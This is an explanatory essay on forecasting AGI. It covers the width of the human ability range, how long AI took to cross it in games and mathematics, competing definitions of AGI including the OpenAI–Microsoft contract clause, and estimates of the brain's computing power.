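The top of the human range is especially hard to measure. A random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from the top 1%. Burnell and colleagues mention a stronger test, in which a system must match the best score in the sample, but warn that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. AI can also change the best human performance. Magnus Carlsen's record chess rating is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs to learn from.

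### Yudkowsky's claim that the range is narrow

The choice of comparison group would matter less if the difference between the median adult and the best person were tiny. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *My Childhood Role Model* that the difference is tiny compared with the full range of possible minds. He writes that people ordinarily imagine a scale of intelligence running from the "village idiot" to Einstein. On his own scale, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the line continues far to the right.

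His reason is that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and perhaps "some minor genetic differences", while a chimpanzee's brain differs from theirs considerably more in design. When he showed the chart at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

The chart has no dates. It is a claim about the space of brain designs, and it could be right even if engineers needed a century to cross the human range. But people have often also concluded that AI will cross the range quickly. If so, a forecaster could choose almost any group of people and get nearly the same date. The forum post *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* argues that the width of the range also matters because it affects how much time will pass between AI useful enough to affect the economy and AI dangerous enough to threaten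 human survival.

AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* agrees that human brains are very similar but disputes that AI will therefore cross the range of human ability quickly. *The range of human intelligence*, also from AI Impacts, argues that harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people would differ in ability however hard it was to improve on the best brains. The fastest and slowest runners also have nearly identical bodies, and a machine with one broken part has almost the same design as a working one, but that similarity doesn't make the working machine easy to build.

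AI Impacts also cites a 1957 study as direct evidence that people differ a lot. It found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. Training and motivation may explain much of that gap, which weakens the evidence.

A more basic objection is that minds may not fit on a single line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) rejects the assumption that they do. A system with uneven abilities can do better than Einstein at one task and worse than the village idiot at another, so the time it takes to cross the human range has to be measured separately for each task.

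### How long machines took to cross it

AI Impacts did this for five tasks.

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program plays at beginner level | 2006: a program's rating passes the best human rating | About 49 |
| Go | Before 1987: programs beat beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 |
| English draughts | About 1956: a program beats novices | 1994: Chinook draws with the world champion | About 38 |
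| ImageNet | 2012: AlexNet beats untrained people | 2015: a network beats a trained annotator | 3 |
| StarCraft | 1998: programs can beat new players | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | About 21 |

Some of the dates are uncertain. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) takes its 1957 date from a graph by Hans Moravec that doesn't seem to give a source. Early Go programs didn't play in tournaments, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about how good they were.

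The top of the human range also differs between tasks. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. The program became world champion without ever beating him. Tinsley was far better than any other player, so a bar set at the second-best person would have given a different date. The figure in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) is only for reaching a high professional level. AlphaStar's opponent had finished about 13th in that year's world championship circuit.

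Even allowing for these problems, the results are strong evidence against the idea that machines always cross the human range quickly. Four of the five crossings took decades. In chess, machines spent almost no time below the level of human beginners, because the first complete chess program seems to have played at that level. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from Yudkowsky's chart if distances on it corresponded to years of work. However, four of the five tasks are games, and the only crossing that didn't take decades was on the task that isn't a game.

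A forecaster who looks only at the top of the range can get a very different impression. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a blog post that compares Yudkowsky's claim with AI Impacts' findings, Scott Alexander notes that Go programs took six months to go from never having won a professional game to beating one of the world's best players. The earlier progress, from losing to children who played with large handicaps, had taken about twenty years.

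Yudkowsky later conceded on X that he had underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein. He added that crossing it had so far taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, which would be about five years.

### Mathematics since 2023

The recent crossing in mathematics was much faster. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated leading chatbots' mathematical ability as only Emerging. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

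Epoch AI designed FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, to be much harder. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. 李 (2026) reports in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Later that month, it also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement labels the test as version 2, so the two scores are not for exactly the same problems, but a revision is very unlikely to explain a rise of more than 90 percentage points in 14 months.

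These percentages don't correspond to percentiles of people. Most adults would presumably score zero on Tier 4, so a system that scored 5% was already far above the median adult, and the whole rise was within a range that only mathematicians reach. Even a very good mathematician would probably struggle with problems from distant fields, so 97.6% may well be beyond any one person. Some mathematicians may still be better than Astra at other parts of the job, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

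Epoch AI has since raised the bar above anything people have achieved, even together. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. This is about the nearest thing to comparing a machine with a whole profession, although some open problems have had far more attention than others, and one that few people have attempted may not be very hard.

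### Why some crossings are faster

The time a machine takes to cross the human range is the width of the range divided by the speed of progress. A short crossing time can therefore mean either that the range is narrow or that progress was fast.

AI progress has sped up a lot over the past few years. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of AI ability. The best score rose by 6 points a year for ordinary language models, and by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason at length before answering. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, a little over three years later. At the earlier pace, that gain would have taken six years.

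Faster computer hardware accounts for much of the speed with which machines crossed the human range in chess. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, one of the best home chess machines of 1984 ran at 4 MHz, while the program that passed the best humans in 2005 ran at 1,200 MHz, a 300-fold increase in clock speed alone. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares old and new versions of a leading program given different amounts of thinking time, and attributes 30% to 50% of the improvement in chess programs to computing power and the rest to better algorithms. If chips had improved half as fast, machines would have taken longer to cross the human range, even though the range would be just as wide.

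Investment affects the speed in the same way. For decades, most Go programs were the work of enthusiasts and small academic groups, and the sudden final jump came after DeepMind put a well-funded team on the problem. AI companies now spend far more on mathematics and programming than anyone ever spent on draughts. The 49 years that chess took are therefore poor evidence that AGI will spend decades inside the human range, and the rapid rise on FrontierMath is poor evidence that mathematicians are all about equally good.

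AI Impacts also cautions that past crossing times are less useful for predicting future ones if progress starts to come from a different source, such as AI systems improving themselves. A forecaster should use the current speed of progress on the task and ask whether it is likely to last.

### A worked example from chess

Chess is a convenient example because the Elo rating system puts people and machines on a single scale. A player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

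1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400)).

The Novag Super Constellation, the 1984 machine running at 4 MHz, was rated 1631. The table shows its expected results against different people, and when machines passed each of them.

| Compared with | Rating | Expected score of the 1984 machine | Machines passed this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | 99% | 1957 |
| Average player | 1500 | 68% | By 1984 |
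| Professional | 2200 | 4% | About 1994 |
| Best human (Kasparov, 2006) | 2851 | 0.1% | 2006 |

The 1994 date is an estimate that assumes ratings rose steadily from the Novag machine to Rybka, a program rated 2902 in 2006. Larger computers reached some of these levels earlier. The ratings of people and machines come from different pools of games, so the expected scores are approximate.

The table has no row for the median adult, who probably doesn't play chess seriously and would do no better than the beginner. Machines therefore reached the human median in about 1957 if they are compared with a representative sample like the one Burnell and colleagues propose. The ladder of Morris and colleagues counts only people with the skill, and machines reached that group's median later, by 1984 at the latest. They reached Level 5 of the ladder in 2006, or in 1997 if Deep Blue's win over Kasparov is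 enough, although winning one match doesn't show that a machine is the stronger player overall.

In 1984, one person could have truthfully said that the Novag machine was better than the average chess player, and another, judging the same machine, that computers were still 22 years from human level at chess.

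## Choose the tasks and the rule for passing

AGI covers many tasks and has no common scale, so a forecaster has to list the tasks, decide how well a machine must do at each, and decide how to combine the results. In chess, which has a single rating scale, the forecaster only has to choose the opponent, and anyone can then work out when machines passed that level.

Current systems are better at some tasks than others, so the same system can count as AGI under one rule and fall well short under another. The choice of tasks and rule would make little difference to the date of AGI if all of a machine's abilities improved together.

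### One profile, three verdicts

Suppose testers measure ten mental abilities in a new system and in a large sample of adults, then calculate the percentage of adults the system beats at each. The numbers here are invented.

| Ability | Adults the system beats |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 99% |
| Problem solving | 98% |
| Producing text, speech and actions | 97% |
| Memory | 90% |
| Social understanding | 80% |
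| Attention | 75% |
| Planning and self-control | 65% |
| Perception | 60% |
| Judging its own knowledge | 40% |
| Learning | 5% |

If the bar is the median adult, this system counts as AGI when judged by its average of 71%, which is well above the bar. It falls far short when judged by its weakest ability, learning, where it beats only one adult in twenty. It passes 80% of the tests, which is enough for a definition that requires "most" abilities but not for one that requires all of them.

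Suppose the developers raise the learning score from 5% to 45% and change nothing else. That might well be the most useful improvement they could make, but it raises the average by only four points and doesn't change the share of tests passed.

Averages let strengths make up for weaknesses, and the problem gets worse if scores have no upper limit. A machine that types 20 times as fast as a person but works at half the human level on nine other tasks averages almost two and a half times the human level.

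The share of tests passed depends on how finely the testers divide the list. The taxonomy of Burnell and colleagues splits learning into six kinds, such as forming concepts and picking up a skill through practice. If the testers scored each kind separately and the system failed all six, it would pass 8 of 15 tests, or 53%, without having changed. The weakest-ability rule avoids both problems, but under it one badly designed test can indefinitely prevent a system from qualifying as AGI.

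The right rule depends on how people will use the machine. If it has to do a whole job alone, its weakest necessary ability matters most, because one kind of failure can ruin the work. If people can take over the parts it does badly, the share of tasks it passes is more informative. A plain average is probably not the best choice for any forecast.

### Definitions based on paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most ...". The tasks are whatever people get paid to do, and the rule for passing is to outperform humans at most of them. This definition has the advantage of measuring something employers and governments care about, regardless of how the system works internally.

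But "most" could refer to workers or to wages. Imagine an economy with 30 office workers who earn $100,000 each and 70 manual workers who earn $40,000 each. A machine that outperforms every office worker but can't do manual work covers 30% of the workers and 52% of the wages.

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes the "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent passes the test for a job if it does the job and the employer hires it without learning that it is an AI. Mann's threshold is passing for half of all jobs, weighted by wages, and he calls the result "transformative AI" rather than AGI. The invented office machine could meet this threshold while 70 people out of 100 kept jobs that no machine could do.

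Small differences in wording also matter. Fletcher and Khan quote Google's definition, which requires a system to be as capable as people at "most cognitive tasks". They also quote Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, who says people often take AGI to mean matching human performance at "all tasks". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, gives OpenAI's definition as "all" economically valuable work instead of "most". Under that wording, the office machine would fail even if the test counted wages.

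Fletcher and Khan also regard company definitions as political instruments, because these definitions draw attention to the abilities a company wants to sell. That is a good reason to read them carefully, but a self-interested definition can still be useful.

Paid work also changes as machines take it over. When software does a task for almost nothing, few people can earn a living from it, and the others move to other work. Machines could take over half of today's jobs and still be unable to do most of the work people are paid for afterwards. A forecaster can avoid this problem by using a fixed list of jobs, such as those that existed in 2020.

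### How AGI became a contract term

OpenAI's definition gained legal force through its partnership with Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies", according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI, according to the company document that Fortune (2024) quoted.

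The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It defined AGI in nearly the same words as the charter, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

A court would have had a lot to interpret in that wording. A 2023 agreement reportedly added a profit threshold. Willison quotes a report by The Information that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so The Decoder wrote that reaching the threshold could take many years.

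The amount of money a system earns doesn't measure what it can do, although it looks easier to check than "most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* points out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. AGI could also fail to reach a set sum. If five companies sold equally capable AGI systems, competition might push prices so close to costs that none of them ever earned $100 billion.

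The reported wording still required judgement, because it referred to the ability to generate profits, and somebody would have had to estimate what a system could earn. A forecaster using this test would have to predict prices, competition and costs as well as technical progress.

The contract also gave each company a reason to prefer its own reading. An early declaration of AGI would have benefited OpenAI by freeing its best technology from Microsoft's licence, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late one. Fletcher and Khan suggest that such a threshold can reward delay and vagueness even when the technology has not changed.

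In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. An independent expert panel would verify any declaration, but the announcement gave the panel no definition of AGI to apply (OpenAI, 2025). The decision mattered less by then because Microsoft had secured rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any developed after AGI. But verification would still have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have expired in 2030.

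The companies changed the terms again on April 27, 2026. The payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence through 2032 is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's announcement (2026) doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that it is. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new company principles from Altman that also put less emphasis on AGI than the charter did.

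### Ten abilities worth 10% each

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks wrote with more than thirty co-authors in October 2025, defines AGI by mental abilities rather than jobs. It deliberately excludes physical skills and specialist know-how. The paper uses the term "Replacement AI" for a system that could do almost all work, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. Such a system might arrive at a different time from AGI.

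The scoring method works as follows:

1. Start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities. Psychologists derived it from over a century of test results with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together tests on which the same people tend to do well.
2. Adapt its broad abilities into a list of ten and make each worth 10% of the total.
3. Divide each 10% among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction (working out a rule from examples) is worth 4%, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs are worth 2% each, and planning and adapting to feedback are worth 1% each.
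4. Give the system tasks for each narrow ability and judge whether it can do them. Many are simple for people, such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Testers should also reword questions, in case the developers trained the model on the originals.
5. Add up the points. A total of 100% means AGI.

The paper applied this to GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). Both are now old, so their scores are useful mainly as history.

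| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

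The gain in total score from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is not enough to forecast how long the remaining 43 points will take. GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at storing memories, retrieving them accurately or working quickly, and those three abilities account for 23 of the missing points, so there is no trend to extrapolate for more than half of the remaining distance. The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, and extending that rate to predict that the rest will take about three and a half more assumes that these three abilities will start to improve.

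Twelve of the 30 points gained came from handling new kinds of input. Ten were for sight and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked entirely, and two were for working memory for images and for combinations of images, sound and text. Adding a new kind of input can raise the score quickly, but developers can do that only once for each kind.

The paper acknowledges that weighting the ten abilities equally is a choice. Someone who considered lasting memory essential might make memory storage worth 30% and reduce the other nine weights proportionally, which would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 44%. Even a system with a total of 90% could have no lasting memory, so the paper recommends publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

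A score of 100% is also a higher bar than "well-educated adult" suggests, because it requires mastering every ability on the list. Many people with university degrees would lose points on keeping a musical beat or judging simple patterns in music.

A theory based on factor analysis can miss an ability that nearly everyone has, because factor analysis finds abilities by looking at how people differ. Remembering why you started a task an hour ago might be one such ability. Tests designed to distinguish between people could therefore leave out an ability that machines lack.

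The scores for individual abilities matter more than the total score when estimating model size. The paper cites two studies that found strong correlations between many AI abilities and the compute used in training, so more compute could plausibly raise scores in mathematics or general knowledge. The score for memory storage stayed at zero between two generations of models, which suggests that this ability may require a different design rather than a larger model.

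### Google DeepMind's profiles

In 2026, Burnell and colleagues published a framework that also has ten parts, though not the same ones. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

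Burnell and colleagues count general knowledge, which is worth a tenth of the total score in *A Definition of AGI*, as only a part of memory, and they list learning and metacognition as separate abilities. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but they want testers to measure it throughout.

In their procedure, testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to a broad sample of adults, and finally plot where the system falls in the human range for each faculty. The tasks should be private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format and difficulty, because a system may do well at multiple-choice questions but badly at the same questions without the choices.

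Evaluators also have to estimate how uncertain their results are, because a task meant to measure attention may measure something else, and the same system can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

Burnell and colleagues say that earlier proposals, including *A Definition of AGI*, lack robust comparisons with people. Their own framework would add those comparisons, but the paper's example profiles are all hypothetical, so it doesn't yet show whether any AI system matches human performance. They also report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, which are some of the faculties forecasters most need to measure.

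The paper comes close to the weakest-ability rule, though it doesn't set a pass mark for AGI. It says that a system worse than people in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence, and that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations.

Few people are likely to be above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, about one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten. A system could therefore have a better profile than most people in the sample and still fail this test.

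The weakest-ability rule also has to allow for abilities that intelligence doesn't require. A blind physicist would score very low on visual perception but still have general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. A forecaster who uses this rule should say which abilities are essential and set a minimum for each, which could be below the median.

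The framework tests a system together with its built-in tools. If a test of historical memory allows internet searches, it measures searching. Giving the people in the sample the same tools makes the comparison fair, but the test may no longer measure memory in either the people or the system.

### Who says that AGI has arrived

A third kind of definition is based on how widely people can use a system, with a fairly low minimum for each use. By such a definition, AGI may have existed for several years.

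In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued in the magazine Noema that the leading language models were already AGI. They based this on a single model's ability to discuss a huge range of topics, perform many kinds of task, work in many languages and follow instructions for things its developers hadn't planned. They compared the models to ENIAC, the electronic computer of 1945, which was already general-purpose even though later computers were vastly better.

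GPT-4, one of the leading models at the time, scored 27% in *A Definition of AGI*. The two assessments are compatible because they differ mainly in how much ability they require in addition to breadth.

Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, made a similar case in Nature in early 2026. They argued that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, but not perfection or the ability to do everything, since no person meets that standard. Part of their evidence was an experiment based on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. This shows that a model can hold a convincing conversation, but a short conversation tests few of the abilities a job requires.

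Other claims have come from people with a commercial or legal interest in the answer. Fletcher and Khan report that Musk claimed in his case against OpenAI that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI. They also report that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has speculated that some current models have reached a kind of AGI, noting that the company's model, Claude, writes code about as well as its top engineers. That is strong evidence of skill in one occupation, but little evidence of breadth.

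Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026). A few days later he called this a "spiritual" statement rather than a literal one, and said AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI isn't officially calling Astra AGI, Android Authority reports.

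According to Forlini, Brockman told reporters that it was reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model, and that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces instead of in the single moment he once expected. His main reason was that Astra can use a computer as a person does, moving through web pages, spreadsheets and forms.

Computer use is evidence of general ability because much office work consists of operating software. A model that can use any program can use the tools of many occupations. OpenAI reports that Astra can lay out a circuit board, animate a car's transmission and draft a tax return, each in software designed for people.

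There is also evidence that Astra copes with unfamiliar tasks. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, says in OpenAI's announcement that Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. He calls this effectively human-level performance on the benchmark.

None of this measures the share of paid work at which Astra outperforms people, which is the criterion in OpenAI's charter. Axios notes that it is not yet known how well the model does such advanced tasks in real use without critical errors. Small error rates add up over a long job. If a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a worker who gets each step right 99% of the time completes only 61% of jobs. At 99.9% per step, the worker completes 95%.

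The technology writer M.G. Siegler objected that although AGI had supposedly arrived, his computer still couldn't automatically get his mother home from the airport. One reply is that this task tests more than intelligence, since even a brilliant human assistant would fail without access to the flight details and the means and permission to pay for a car. But OpenAI's definition requires "highly autonomous" systems, so it matters whether a system can be trusted with that access.

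### Originality and lasting learning

Some people say that current systems lack originality and so are not AGI. The strong form of this objection, that AI can only repeat its training data, no longer holds. Astra, for example, helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. A weaker form, that AI systems rarely come up with important new questions or ideas by themselves, is harder to assess.

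Burnell and colleagues say that people often call a product creative if it is both new and good, but that judgements of quality are subjective and vary between fields. They suggest testing the mental processes behind creativity, such as the ability to produce many different ideas. A forecaster who wants to require originality must also say how much. Most people never prove a new theorem or found a school of painting, so requiring that much would test for more than ordinary human intelligence.

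The lack of lasting learning is a stronger objection. A new employee improves over months by remembering corrections and learning how colleagues like things done. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from the text they are given, while a truly adaptable system should keep learning new skills and retain them.

Developers can work around this by letting a system save notes, search old files or reread long records of its work. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use one ability to hide a weakness in another. It argues that rereading long records takes a lot of computation and fails when a task depends on weeks of experience. An assistant that saved 5,000 words of notes every working day would have more than a million words after a year. It would have to process all of them for each new task, or search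 them and risk missing something important.

The best reply is that people rely on notes and files too, and a definition based on performance shouldn't depend on where a memory is stored. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how well a system learns from its notes. If a system with a notebook improves over six months as much as a new employee does, it has lasting learning for practical purposes. Giving both the same job and the same corrections would test this.

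Whether notes count as lasting learning affects both the verdict and the size estimate. If they do, ordinary files can hold some of what a person keeps in the brain, and the model doesn't need parameters for it. If lasting learning requires a system to keep changing its own parameters, the forecaster also has to allow for the computation those changes take after initial training.

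## Estimate the size from the human brain

A forecaster can use the brain's signals per second to estimate the compute needed to run a model, and the number of connections between brain cells to estimate its parameter count. Careful estimates based on the same cells still differ by factors of thousands, mostly because forecasters disagree about how much compute or how many parameters each connection represents.

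### From spikes to FLOP/s

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the most detailed estimate of running compute. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to do any mental task a human brain can do.

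A human brain has about 100 billion neurons. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse called a spike travels down its branching fibre to many synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At each synapse, the spike makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The strength of this effect differs between synapses and changes as a person learns.

Carlsmith's main method multiplies three numbers:

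running compute ≈ synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| **Running compute** | **10¹³ FLOP/s** | **10¹⁷ FLOP/s** |

The synapse count is based on an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. The spike rate is lower than in many older estimates, some of which were based on 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith prefers a low rate because spikes use a lot of energy. According to one study he cites, an average of only 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings from living brains also tend to pick up the most active cells, so they can overstate the average rate.

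One FLOP per spike is enough if the only operation that matters is adding the synapse's strength to a running total in the receiving neuron. But a spike's effect rises and fades over milliseconds, and one published estimate for computing this is 40 FLOP. The upper figure of 100 covers this and leaves a margin for other details.

The estimate spans four orders of magnitude. Two come from the number of FLOP per spike, so even a perfect count of synapses and spikes would leave a hundredfold uncertainty. Nobody can remove that uncertainty without knowing what the brain is computing.

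A model of the brain also has to work out when each neuron fires. The simplest rule, which AI networks use, would take about 10¹³ FLOP/s for all the neurons if applied 100 times a second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the electrical currents in a neuron, needs about 120 FLOP per neuron for every tenth of a millisecond, or roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. These estimates span the same range as before, so including firing doesn't change the order of magnitude. Carlsmith thinks that learning also fits within this range, and that other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that drift between cells, add little because most of them are slower or less precise.

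### What the other methods add

Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), presents this estimate alongside those from three other methods. The table includes the main variants.

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Count spikes at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scale up from the retina, using Moravec's estimate | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Scale up from the retina, using neural networks | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
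| Scale up from image recognition | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical limit on 20 watts | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Compare the brain's communication with a computer's | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Scaling up means finding a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, measuring the program's computation and multiplying by how much bigger the whole brain is. Moravec estimated that the retina's work of detecting edges and motion takes 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, cells, synapses or energy use. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed. Neural networks that predict the firing of its cells need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina, though they probably do far more arithmetic than the job requires.

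For image recognition, the calculation starts with a network that takes about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle estimate, Carlsmith guesses that this kind of task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity and that fully human performance would take 100 times as much computation as the network uses, though he calls both guesses "very made-up". They give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

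The physical limit comes from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. Several of the experts were confident that matching the brain takes far less, though this figure isn't a strict limit because the brain may not use operations that resemble FLOP.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the task, with less than a 10% chance that it requires more than 10²¹. Several of the methods allow figures near 10¹⁵, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them include at least one guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

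### Ways the count could be wrong

The estimate assumes that a computer can ignore a synapse until a spike arrives. If it has to update every synapse once a millisecond, the requirement rises to between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Neurons may also be more complicated than the simple models assume. One group trained a neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and the network needed about 10⁷ FLOP per simulated millisecond. At that rate, simulating a whole brain would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

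On the other hand, counting small parts can greatly exaggerate a machine's computing power. Carlsmith applies his own method to a V100, an Nvidia chip with about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip actually performs about 10¹⁴. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked would overestimate its power by a factor of about 200,000.

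Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing. That seems right, although neuroscientists are in a poor position to judge. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when he wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

### Human-level AI on a gaming computer

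In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes put a 75% probability on a single gaming computer from January 2023 being able to run human-level AGI at human speed. He had in mind a computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. His estimate is for running the finished program, after researchers have spent about three years making it efficient.

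His estimate of running compute starts from Carlsmith's formula and goes as follows:

1. Use 10¹⁴ synapses, since the figure of 10¹⁵ seems to rest on generous rounding. With 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, that makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses per second.
2. Allow one FLOP per spike. According to one theory that Byrnes finds plausible, much of what a cortical neuron does with its inputs amounts to simple logic ("if these ten arrive together, or those ten do"), which could take even less.
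3. Reduce the total further, perhaps a hundredfold, because engineers who understood the brain's method could program it directly instead of simulating neurons.

The first two steps already give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Byrnes admits he can't justify the size of the reduction in the third step, so he treats it as a safety margin and uses 10¹⁴ as a generous upper bound.

He explains the third step with a pocket calculator. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles, or it can take vastly longer by simulating every transistor of a calculator that is multiplying them. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce its behaviour perfectly struggled to do so on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times as fast, but people in the 1990s had played the same games on 25-megahertz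 PCs with less faithful software.

The examples show how much computation needless detail can add, but the people who wrote the fast console software knew roughly what the console was doing. Until someone understands the brain that well, engineers may have to copy more of its detail or use a method less efficient than the brain's. Other experts also give higher figures. David Dalrymple, whom Carlsmith consulted, has argued on X for the equivalent of 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which would bring the total to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

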